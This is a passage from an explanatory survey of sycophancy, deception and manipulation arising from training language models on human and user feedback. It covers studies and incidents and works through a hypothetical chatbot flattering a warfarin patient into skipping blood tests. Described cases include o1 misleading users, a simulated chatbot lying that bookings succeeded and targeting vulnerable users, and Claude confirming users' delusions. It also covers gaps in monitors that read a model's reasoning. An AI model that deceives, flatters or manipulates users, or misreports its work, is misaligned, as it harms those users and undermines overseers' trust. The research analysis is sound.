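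The critique has limits too. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would have judged the corrected model's answers more accurately. They also changed several things at once. When they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but they did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but the newer model or the prompts must explain some of the remaining difference from the original result.

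The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward's weakness was realistic, since real raters also tend to write a few easy tests. It isn't surprising that a model rewarded for passing easy tests writes wrong programs that pass them.

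There is still good evidence that training can produce errors that are harder for people to catch, at least when the reward depends on checks as shallow as the raters' own. The question-answering figures are a poor guide to how much this happens in ordinary RLHF. The corrected experiment also fits the theorem, which predicts trouble only when the behaviour that looks best isn't the best. Once the reward model could compare an argument with the story, a true answer became an easier way to earn a high score.

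Chandna and colleagues accept the general worry that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

### Misreporting by released models

Users of a released model are often in the position of the rater who reads only the log. Lang and colleagues point out that people who ask ChatGPT to search the web don't see the pages it reads but can still rate its answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If a user asks an agent to fix a program and it replies that all the tests pass, she may never find out whether it ran them.

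OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, contains direct evidence of misreporting. OpenAI built a simple monitor to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it was knowingly giving users false information or omitting something crucial. Lang and colleagues cite the card as showing that o1 sometimes did both. Users see only the answer, so they can't compare it with the reasoning as the monitor can.

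This evidence doesn't show why o1 misled people. Training on feedback from raters who couldn't see its work is one possible cause, but a developer would have to compare the model before and after that training to test this. o1 is also an old model, so how often it misled users is a poor guide to how often its successors do.

Such a monitor also finds only cases where the model's reasoning contradicts its answer. It might catch a chatbot that notes the warfarin warning in its reasoning but omits it from the reply, but it would miss one that invents a reassuring review if nothing in its reasoning suggests the review is false. It would also have flagged nothing in the case of the robot hand.

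## Raters who are flattered or manipulated

Suppose the warfarin patient knows all the relevant facts. In the first week, the chatbot correctly tells her that St John's wort weakens warfarin. She decides not to take the herb and asks the chatbot to be blunt with her if she ever starts taking risks. She talks to it every evening after that. By the sixth week she is taking the herb, has skipped two blood tests, and gives the chatbot a thumbs-up most nights.

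| Week | What the chatbot does | What changes in her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains the interaction and recommends regular blood tests | Nothing |
| 2 | Tells her that she reads her own body better than any clinic could | Her trust: she stops taking the clinic's advice seriously |
| 4 | Calls each of the clinic's warnings disrespectful | Her standards: she marks down any reply that contains a warning |
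| 6 | Praises her for living without fear | Her wishes: she cares more about feeling free than about avoiding a clot |

*Manipulation* means changing a rater's standards, trust or wishes by means that bypass good reasons. A rater who was only deceived would probably withdraw her approval if someone showed her that the safety review she relied on didn't exist, because her standards were sound. But correcting the facts does little for this patient, who would reply that she knows what the herb does to her warfarin and has decided what matters to her. A change in trust can also protect false beliefs, because she will discount the clinic's corrections.

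In Lang and colleagues' model, flattery can change how much a rater minds a harm without changing how likely she thinks it is. Their careful rater valued the St John's wort reply at 0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × 5, or −12.5, until the invented safety review changed her probabilities. Six weeks of flattery don't change the patient's probabilities, but suppose a clot now counts as only −3 to her. She then values the reply at 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 5, or 1, and approves it.

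Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland, or it could pressure him, without his noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment. In the second case he has the facts right, but his judgment no longer reflects his own values.

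People also change their values for good reasons. A haematologist might describe what years of blood tests involve, and the patient might then decide to accept a slightly higher risk to have fewer tests. That description is relevant to her decision, and would be a poor reason to make the same choice if the risk were much larger. The chatbot's praise would have worked equally well whatever she was inclined to do.

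Flattery can also raise a rating without changing the rater. On the first evening, the patient may press the button because she enjoyed a compliment. This sycophancy makes her verdict a worse guide to harm, but she would still object the next day if the chatbot told her to skip a blood test.

### Which self should judge

The patient would have called the sixth week's replies harmful in the first week, but by the sixth week she calls them kind. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. They begin with Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because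 she would be easier to satisfy without them, and her satisfaction at the end would be real.

The standard mathematical model of an AI agent has states of the world, actions, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change the person as well as the world, with probabilities

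$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),$$

and the value of what happens, $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, depends on which θ does the evaluating. If one way of behaving is best according to every θ the person could reach, it doesn't matter which one the developer picks. Otherwise the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and the developer has to choose.

One of their examples is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob currently values each showing at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would value each at +100. Leaving him alone is worth 0. Suppose the system shows him the material three times. His initial self scores this at −300 and his final self at +300. If each showing gets the score Bob would give it at that moment, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. A system that maximises this running total will therefore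 convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, where one action moves the person permanently from the first to the second. Suppose her long-run average reward would be higher after the change than the best she could get without it. Then a system that maximizes the sum of her moment-by-moment rewards will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead, because the later gains eventually outweigh any one-off loss of reward from changing her.

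Shortening the system's planning horizon blocks this kind of influence but allows another. Clickbait pleases a reader now but makes her distrust the site later, so a system will choose it if it looks only one step ahead, but not if it looks further.

Letting the initial self judge everything can go badly, as in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial self will push him into poetry and keep him there after he comes to hate it. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, an assistant following the same rule would have kept him one, even if he later changed his mind.

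They compare eight possible objectives and find a serious problem with each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for making her easier to please |
| Her final self's | Ignores everything her earlier selves objected to |
| Her initial self's | Can lock in early views, or make her later self miserable |
| The selves she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still influence her badly |
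| Her own at each moment, if the system leaves her natural development unchanged | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Her own at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One self that the developer considers correct | Someone has to decide which self that is |
| Every self she could become, each of which must find the system at least as good as its absence | One dissenting self can block everything useful |

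The last rule, which sounds the most cautious, permits only inaction in Bob's case, because his initial self objects to every showing. For the warfarin patient, it would rule out the flattery, because her first-week self would rather have no chatbot than one that talks her out of blood tests. But it might also rule out good advice, if she could turn into someone who resents being reminded about her health.

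The numbers alone are not enough to decide between the selves. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics could describe a version of Bob's story in which the influence seems welcome. If the conspiracy material is replaced with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, most people will side with the later self. The two stories differ in how the change came about and what it did for the person, and neither is in the reward function.

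That gives a reason to prefer the patient's first-week verdict, which she reached by considering what the herb does. She changed her mind by the sixth week because the chatbot kept praising her. If she had done so after a long talk with the haematologist instead, the later verdict would be the better one to use. The choice between verdicts matters less to a hedonist, who would count the pain of a clot as a harm whichever verdict she gave, or to an objective-list theorist, who would count the loss of health. It is hardest for a desire theorist, who has to say which desires count.

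Developers who collect verdicts choose which self judges without discussing it. A rater judges a reply after reading it, so Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to letting the final self judge. This matters little when a stranger spends two minutes on a reply, but much more when the rater is a user who has talked to the chatbot every night for six weeks.

### Agreement that people rate highly

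The best-known experiments on what sycophancy does to users appear in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful actions such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe their conflicts and other users vote on who was in the wrong. In all 2,000 posts, the vote had gone against the poster.

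The models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. For the general requests, Cheng and colleagues report a rate 48% higher than that of people, and their headline figure is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". They don't state outright whether these are relative increases or percentage points, but they almost certainly mean points. They label each model in their charts with its difference from the human rate, which was 39% for the general requests and 0% for the Reddit posts, and a relative increase over zero is impossible. On the general requests, then, the models endorsed about 87% of actions, more than twice the human rate, whereas a relative increase of 48% would have put them at only about 58%.

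The rates leave out replies that didn't clearly take a side. For a typical model, only 885 of the general requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements got a reply that counted, less than a third of each set. So 87% is the share of endorsements among replies that took a side, and a user who asked for advice would often have got a less definite answer.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit, in which the community had judged the person wrong but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. They read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy, compared with criticism, on seven-point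 scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, reply style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
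| Willingness to ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave better ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. They also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Three quarters of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with half of those who had read endorsement.

Making a sycophantic reply sound warmer and more human didn't change its effect on people's judgments or intentions. Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't change that effect either, although they trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it. Warning labels may therefore lower a chatbot's ratings without protecting its users. Some participants called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", and the effect on judgment was stronger among people who thought the adviser more objective.

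The experiments come close to manipulation as defined here, because the sycophantic replies seldom gave people new facts about the conflict. The sycophantic replies were also less likely than the critical ones to mention the other person's point of view. But when participants discussed their own conflicts, no one outside the conversation had judged who was right. A participant may have been in the right, so her greater confidence wasn't necessarily a mistake. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, but didn't check whether they later made up with anyone. If some of them should have apologised and didn't, the harm fell partly on a friend or relative who never rated the chatbot.

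### Sycophantic advice that still moderates

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. About 1,500 American adults each did ten of 30 decision tasks from economics and related fields, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, investing savings, and estimating a tax bill. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or spent about three minutes discussing the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some conversations, the chatbot had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

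Conlon and Schwardmann found that conversations with an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, even though the chatbot was sycophantic. Of the 249 researchers they asked to predict the result, 82% expected the two groups to end further apart, as they should if sycophantic advice makes people more extreme. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning. But people who leaned towards a higher answer moved down by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and people who leaned towards a lower one moved up by 0.10. Without advice the two groups ended about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the conversations closed roughly a fifth of the gap.

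| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations that supported the participant's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap, compared with no chatbot | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Usefulness, on a five-point scale | — | 0.07 lower than the ordinary chatbot |
| Enjoyment, on a five-point scale | — | 0.03 lower |
| Share who wanted the same chatbot again | — | 1.5 points lower (borderline significance) |

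The estimated gap was smaller in 25 of the 30 tasks. The ordinary chatbot also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore think the chatbots passed on useful information despite their slant. But most of the tasks have no correct answer, and someone who gives a little less to a stranger after talking to a chatbot hasn't necessarily made a better decision.

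They suggest that people allow for the flattery they expect. Suppose the honest advice would be *x*, the chatbot adds a slant *b* towards the user's leaning, and she expects a slant of *b̂* and subtracts it. She is left with

$$x+b-\hat b.$$

If she expects exactly as much slant as she gets, she corrects for it and recovers the honest advice. If the chatbot flatters her more than she expects, the excess pushes her further in the direction she was already leaning. This would explain why the extra instruction removed most of the benefit. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices more than others did, but that comparison was correlational, and frequent users may differ from other people in other ways.

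### How both results can hold

Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who talked to an AI with people who didn't, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed people's behaviour with one that criticised it. Cheng and colleagues had no group without advice, and they left out a neutral reply partly because participants tended to read neutrality as approval.

Suppose a woman would rate her confidence that she was right in a quarrel at 4 out of 7 if she talked to nobody. A flattering chatbot might leave her at 4 while a critical one lowers her to 3, or the flattering one might raise her to 5 while the critical one leaves her at 4. Cheng and colleagues would find a one-point difference in both cases, but only in the second does flattery make her more confident than talking to nobody would. The same problem of choosing a default for comparison arises in measuring harm.

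The results agree where the comparisons overlap. Making the chatbot more sycophantic pushed people back towards their original leanings in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and made people more certain that they were right in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The experiments also differed in how sycophantic the chatbots were. An ordinary chatbot that supports a user's leaning with 62% of its points still opposes it with the other 38%, which gives her much more to reconsider than a reply that simply endorses her side of a quarrel.

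The findings about preferences are also compatible. People may prefer a chatbot that approves of them to one that criticises them, yet not want more approval than ordinary chatbots already provide. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level of validation users like best. They also tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including some released in 2026. All were sycophantic by their measure, but sycophancy did not rise significantly after 2024.

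The subject of the advice probably also matters. A chatbot can explain how tax brackets work, but when a user describes a quarrel with her sister, it has only her side of the story. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more damage where a person's identity is at stake. Neither study shows whether someone who discusses a quarrel with an ordinary chatbot ends up less fair to the other person than if she had kept it to herself. Neither followed people for weeks, so they can't show whether the warfarin patient would learn to allow for the flattery or come to depend on it.

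### Distorted judgment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's judgment by giving him false beliefs, leading him to hand over moral judgments to the AI, or leading him to hand over decisions that ought to express his own values. They rated each conversation's *potential* to do this, since they usually couldn't tell what a user's values were or what he did next. In some conversations they also found signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user saying he regretted following the advice.

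The table combines these rates with thumbs-up ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
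| Value judgments | 0.01–0.1% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

Severe cases were rare, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, though a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

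Claude most often distorted users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright invention. In some of the worst conversations, users described being stalked or watched, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Many of these users asked for confirmation, got it, and built a more elaborate story on it. Users who handed over moral judgments tended to follow a steadier pattern, repeatedly asking whether they or their partners were in the wrong and accepting the answer.

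Users who acted on false beliefs rated their conversations very differently from users who acted on words Claude had written for them. The first group included people who had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Most of them still believed the theories, and they rated their conversations more favorably than average. People in the second group had often sent a message written by Claude to a partner or relative. Some regretted it at once, saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

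One likely reason is that people who send a message usually get a reply. A user who sends his girlfriend a speech that doesn't sound like him soon hears what she thinks of it, while a user who believes his neighbours are spying on him may never see evidence he accepts. But the method also explains part of the contrast. Regret was one of the signs the classifiers used to decide that an action had gone against someone's values, so low ratings in that group are unsurprising. Users who sent such messages and never noticed a problem wouldn't have been counted.

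Raw approval fails most clearly as a measure of harm when users have distorted beliefs, and these users are also the least likely to correct their ratings later. If a developer asked them again after a month, they would probably still approve.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model, which they call a preference model, would favour distorting replies. Anthropic had trained the model, which was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgment, and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reward model then chose the best reply from groups of increasing size. If it had favoured distorting replies, they would have become more common among its choices as the groups grew, but their frequency did not change much.

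This result is milder than the thumbs-up figures would suggest, but it is not reassuring, because a model trained to value honesty and harmlessness should have avoided many of these replies. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader classified the replies inconsistently, which might have hidden a real effect in either direction.

The thumbs-up figures have limits. Users decide when to give a rating, and it applies to the whole conversation, so a man who got 40 good answers and one bad one may have approved of the 40. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues did find the same pattern across different subjects, so the higher approval isn't just a result of people liking conversations about relationships. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during 2025, but changes in the models, in who gave ratings,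 or in how much people confided could have caused that.

### What happened when developers used thumbs-up data

A public example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

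The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

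The incident is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data than it may seem. OpenAI offered only an early assessment of its own product and didn't publish a test with the new reward signal removed. The users who tried the update may have liked its fresher information or better memory more than its flattery. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend before it withdrew the model, so users' verdicts, which helped get the update released, may also have helped get it withdrawn.

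In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with replies that people enjoy at first but soon resent. But Alice's assistant also maximised long-term satisfaction, by changing what satisfied her. The warfarin patient would give a developer a more favourable verdict after six weeks than after one evening.

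A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced much worse behaviour in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Some of these users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Others wanted to book a ticket, and gave bad ratings if they heard that the booking had failed.

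The chatbot had safety training at the start, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the drug users and telling travellers that failed bookings had succeeded. The booking case is deception, since the traveller's standards are sound but they believe something false. When the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot mostly stopped lying about bookings. Instead, it learned to talk travellers out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That is closer to manipulation, because the traveller stops wanting what the chatbot has failed to provide.

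Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy conversations vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave the others sensible advice. Suppose vulnerable users approve only of encouragement and everyone else only of sensible advice. Among 100 users, a chatbot that encourages everyone gets 2 approvals, one that is sensible with everyone gets 98, and one that gives each group what it approves of gets 100. A developer who looked only at the approval rate would see the third chatbot as a slight improvement on the second.

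The original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users did not differ on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved models' scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

These results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens with real people. The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward. The model also often had a description of the user that made vulnerable people easy to identify, although the result didn't depend on describing them as gullible. The models are also old and small. Sharma and colleagues' thumbs-up figures are better evidence that some real users reward replies that could harm them.

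### Users and paid annotators

An important difference between users and paid annotators, according to Williams and colleagues, is how much a model can find out about them. A user's messages can reveal that she is lonely, proud of her judgment or angry with her clinic, and training on her ratings can teach the model to use this information. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will later read the conversation, so it can win the annotator's approval only in ways that work on annotators in general, such as confident writing or invented statistics.

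An annotator also has less reason to enjoy the flattery. When the chatbot tells the warfarin patient that she reads her body better than any clinic could, the annotator isn't the one being praised and may find the compliment odd. Her written instructions can include a rule to penalise excessive agreement. Unlike the patient, she hasn't spent six weeks getting used to the chatbot and doesn't need it to take her side.

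This protection has gaps. In the first two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants judged replies about other people's quarrels, as annotators do, and still preferred the flattering ones. They had been asked to imagine themselves as the person in the quarrel, and instructions that tell annotators to put themselves in the user's place might have the same effect. Some developers also ask annotators to chat with the model before rating it, and these chats can give the model clues about them, as chats with users do.

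Users know things that annotators have to guess, such as whether a joke was unwelcome or last month's advice turned out badly. A developer could collect both kinds of verdict and look closely at replies that users love and annotators reject. The sixth-week reply, which praises the patient for living without fear after she has skipped two blood tests, would probably be among them. This comparison would probably miss the second-week reply, because an annotator who read only that evening's conversation might see only a compliment.

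## Reward models and the effect of optimising for approval

Annotators will miss some harmful replies, such as the second week's compliment. If they miss only two harmful replies in every hundred, a developer might accept that. But training makes high-scoring replies more common, including those that score well because nobody noticed the harm they do, so the two in every hundred may become many more.

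### How a rare harm becomes common

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot answers questions about herbal remedies. Before RLHF, 88% of its replies are harmless, 10% are visibly harmful, for example because they mock the patient, and 2% resemble the St John's wort reply, whose harm the raters miss. A harmless reply gets a reward of 0 and a visibly harmful one gets −2. A reply whose harm the raters miss gets +1, because they like a confident recommendation more than a referral to a pharmacist.

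As before, training to the exact solution multiplies each group's share by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the reward and β the optimisation pressure. At a pressure of 3, the three groups get these weights:

$$0.88\times e^{0}=0.88,\qquad 0.10\times e^{-6}\approx 0.0002,\qquad 0.02\times e^{3}\approx 0.4017.$$

The weights add up to about 1.282, so missed harms now make up 0.4017 / 1.282, or 31%, of all replies.

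| Pressure (β) | Harmless | Visible harm | Missed harm | Total harm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 12% | −0.18 |
| 1 | 93% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 7% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.02% | 31% | 31% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 23% | under 0.001% | 77% | 77% | 0.77 |

Light training for approval reduces total harm, because the harms that judges notice disappear faster than the harms they miss spread. Total harm falls from 12% to a minimum of just under 7% when optimisation pressure is about 0.8. Beyond that it keeps rising, and it passes 12% again at about 1.8.

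A developer who relied on raters would see none of this, because the average reward rises throughout and the share of replies that raters call harmful falls from 10% to almost zero.

The result depends on the extra reward for missed harms. If they scored 0, like harmless replies, total harm would fall to 3.7% at a pressure of 1 and about 2.2% at 3 and 5. The missed harms would remain after training but would hardly increase. A harmful reply becomes common only if it pleases raters more than the harmless alternatives do. This is likely when the same feature causes both the harm and the approval, as when a chatbot agrees with a user who is wrong.

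### The covariance theorem

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let *g* measure any behaviour, for instance by taking the value 1 when a reply is harmful and 0 when it isn't. For a given prompt, training to the exact solution changes the average of *g* by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\;e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(\beta)},\qquad Z(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left[e^{\beta r}\right].$$

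The covariance is positive if replies with the behaviour tend to have large weights, and negative if they tend to have small ones. *Z* is the normalising constant, 1.282 in the example. At a pressure of 3, the average of *g* times the weight is 0.402. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 0.12 × 1.282, leaves a covariance of about 0.248. Dividing by 1.282 gives 0.194, the rise from 12% to 31%.

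When the pressure is weak, whether a behaviour becomes more or less common depends only on whether replies with it have a higher average reward than replies without it. In the example, harmful replies average −1.5 and harmless ones 0, so weak training reduces harm. But stronger pressure gives more weight to the highest rewards, and a few replies with very high rewards can reverse the direction. A developer who relied on harmful replies scoring worse on average would predict the direction correctly at a pressure of 1 but not at 3.

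Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling *N* replies and returning the one with the highest score. For this *best-of-N* method, Shapira and colleagues show that the change is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\;U^{N-1}\right),$$

where *U* is the share of the original model's replies that score no higher than the given one, assuming no ties. In the example, a missed harm wins whenever at least one appears among the *N* samples, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98^*N*. With 32 samples that is 48%.

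To find out how often real reward models have such a tilt, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken opinion about the answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As the theory predicts, increasing *N* in best-of-*N* selection made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Agreeing with a wrong answer to a trivia question rarely hurts anyone, but the same tilt would be dangerous if a user wrongly believed that her herb was safe to take with warfarin.

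They trace the tilt to comparisons between a reply that agrees and one that corrects. In the Bradley–Terry model, agreement gets the higher average reward if its average log-odds of winning are positive. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is (9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10, or about −0.09, so corrections get slightly more reward even though most of the comparisons favour agreement. Near-unanimous objections to a few bad replies can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, but raters can't object to a harm they don't know about.

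### Two ways for a reward to be wrong

In the example, the reward model reproduces the raters' verdicts perfectly, and the trouble comes from what the raters missed. A reward model can also mispredict raters' verdicts. The OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies this second kind of error.

Human verdicts were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked what the gold model thought of the results. The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score continued to rise. For best-of-*N*, the gold score followed the curve

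$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*. Gao and his co-authors chose this formula using values of *N* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

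These findings are about how well one model copies another's verdicts. They don't cover mistakes that the raters share, which a perfect proxy would copy. In the herbal example, total harm reaches 77% without the kind of over-optimisation Gao and colleagues measured, because the raters' own scores never fall.

### What preference data reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave early evidence that people's preferences encourage models to agree with users. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six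 percentage points.

They then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the endorsements, which were the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections offered no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

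Best-of-*N* selection with this reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning against it increased some kinds. The language model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. In another test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truth chose them.

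A newer study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less general than this history implies. The study distinguishes between justified and unjustified agreement with a user's claim. The researchers used an AI grader to score how much replies agreed with the user in three human preference datasets, including the one that Sharma, Tong and colleagues had analysed.

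| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (website users) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

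The differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example where the user's factual claim was correct. More worryingly, the last column shows that visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured replies that took the user's side on a moral or personal question when the user's claim was wrong, while the annotators recruited for Community Alignment slightly disfavoured such replies. The datasets also differ in their prompts and replies, so the contrast doesn't show that one group is more easily flattered.

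Optimisation can amplify a weak preference. Ignoring ties, the figures for HH-RLHF correspond to a reward difference of about 0.35 in favour of the more agreeable reply. If agreement alone accounted for that difference, a pressure of 5 would multiply the odds of agreeing by about six. This is a rough illustration, because agreeable replies may also have been better in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the preferences but didn't train a model on them.

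Tests of recent reward models give more direct evidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including one that led a standard leaderboard. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no view. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreement between 24% and 63% of the time. The models could already identify the right answers to these questions, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors.

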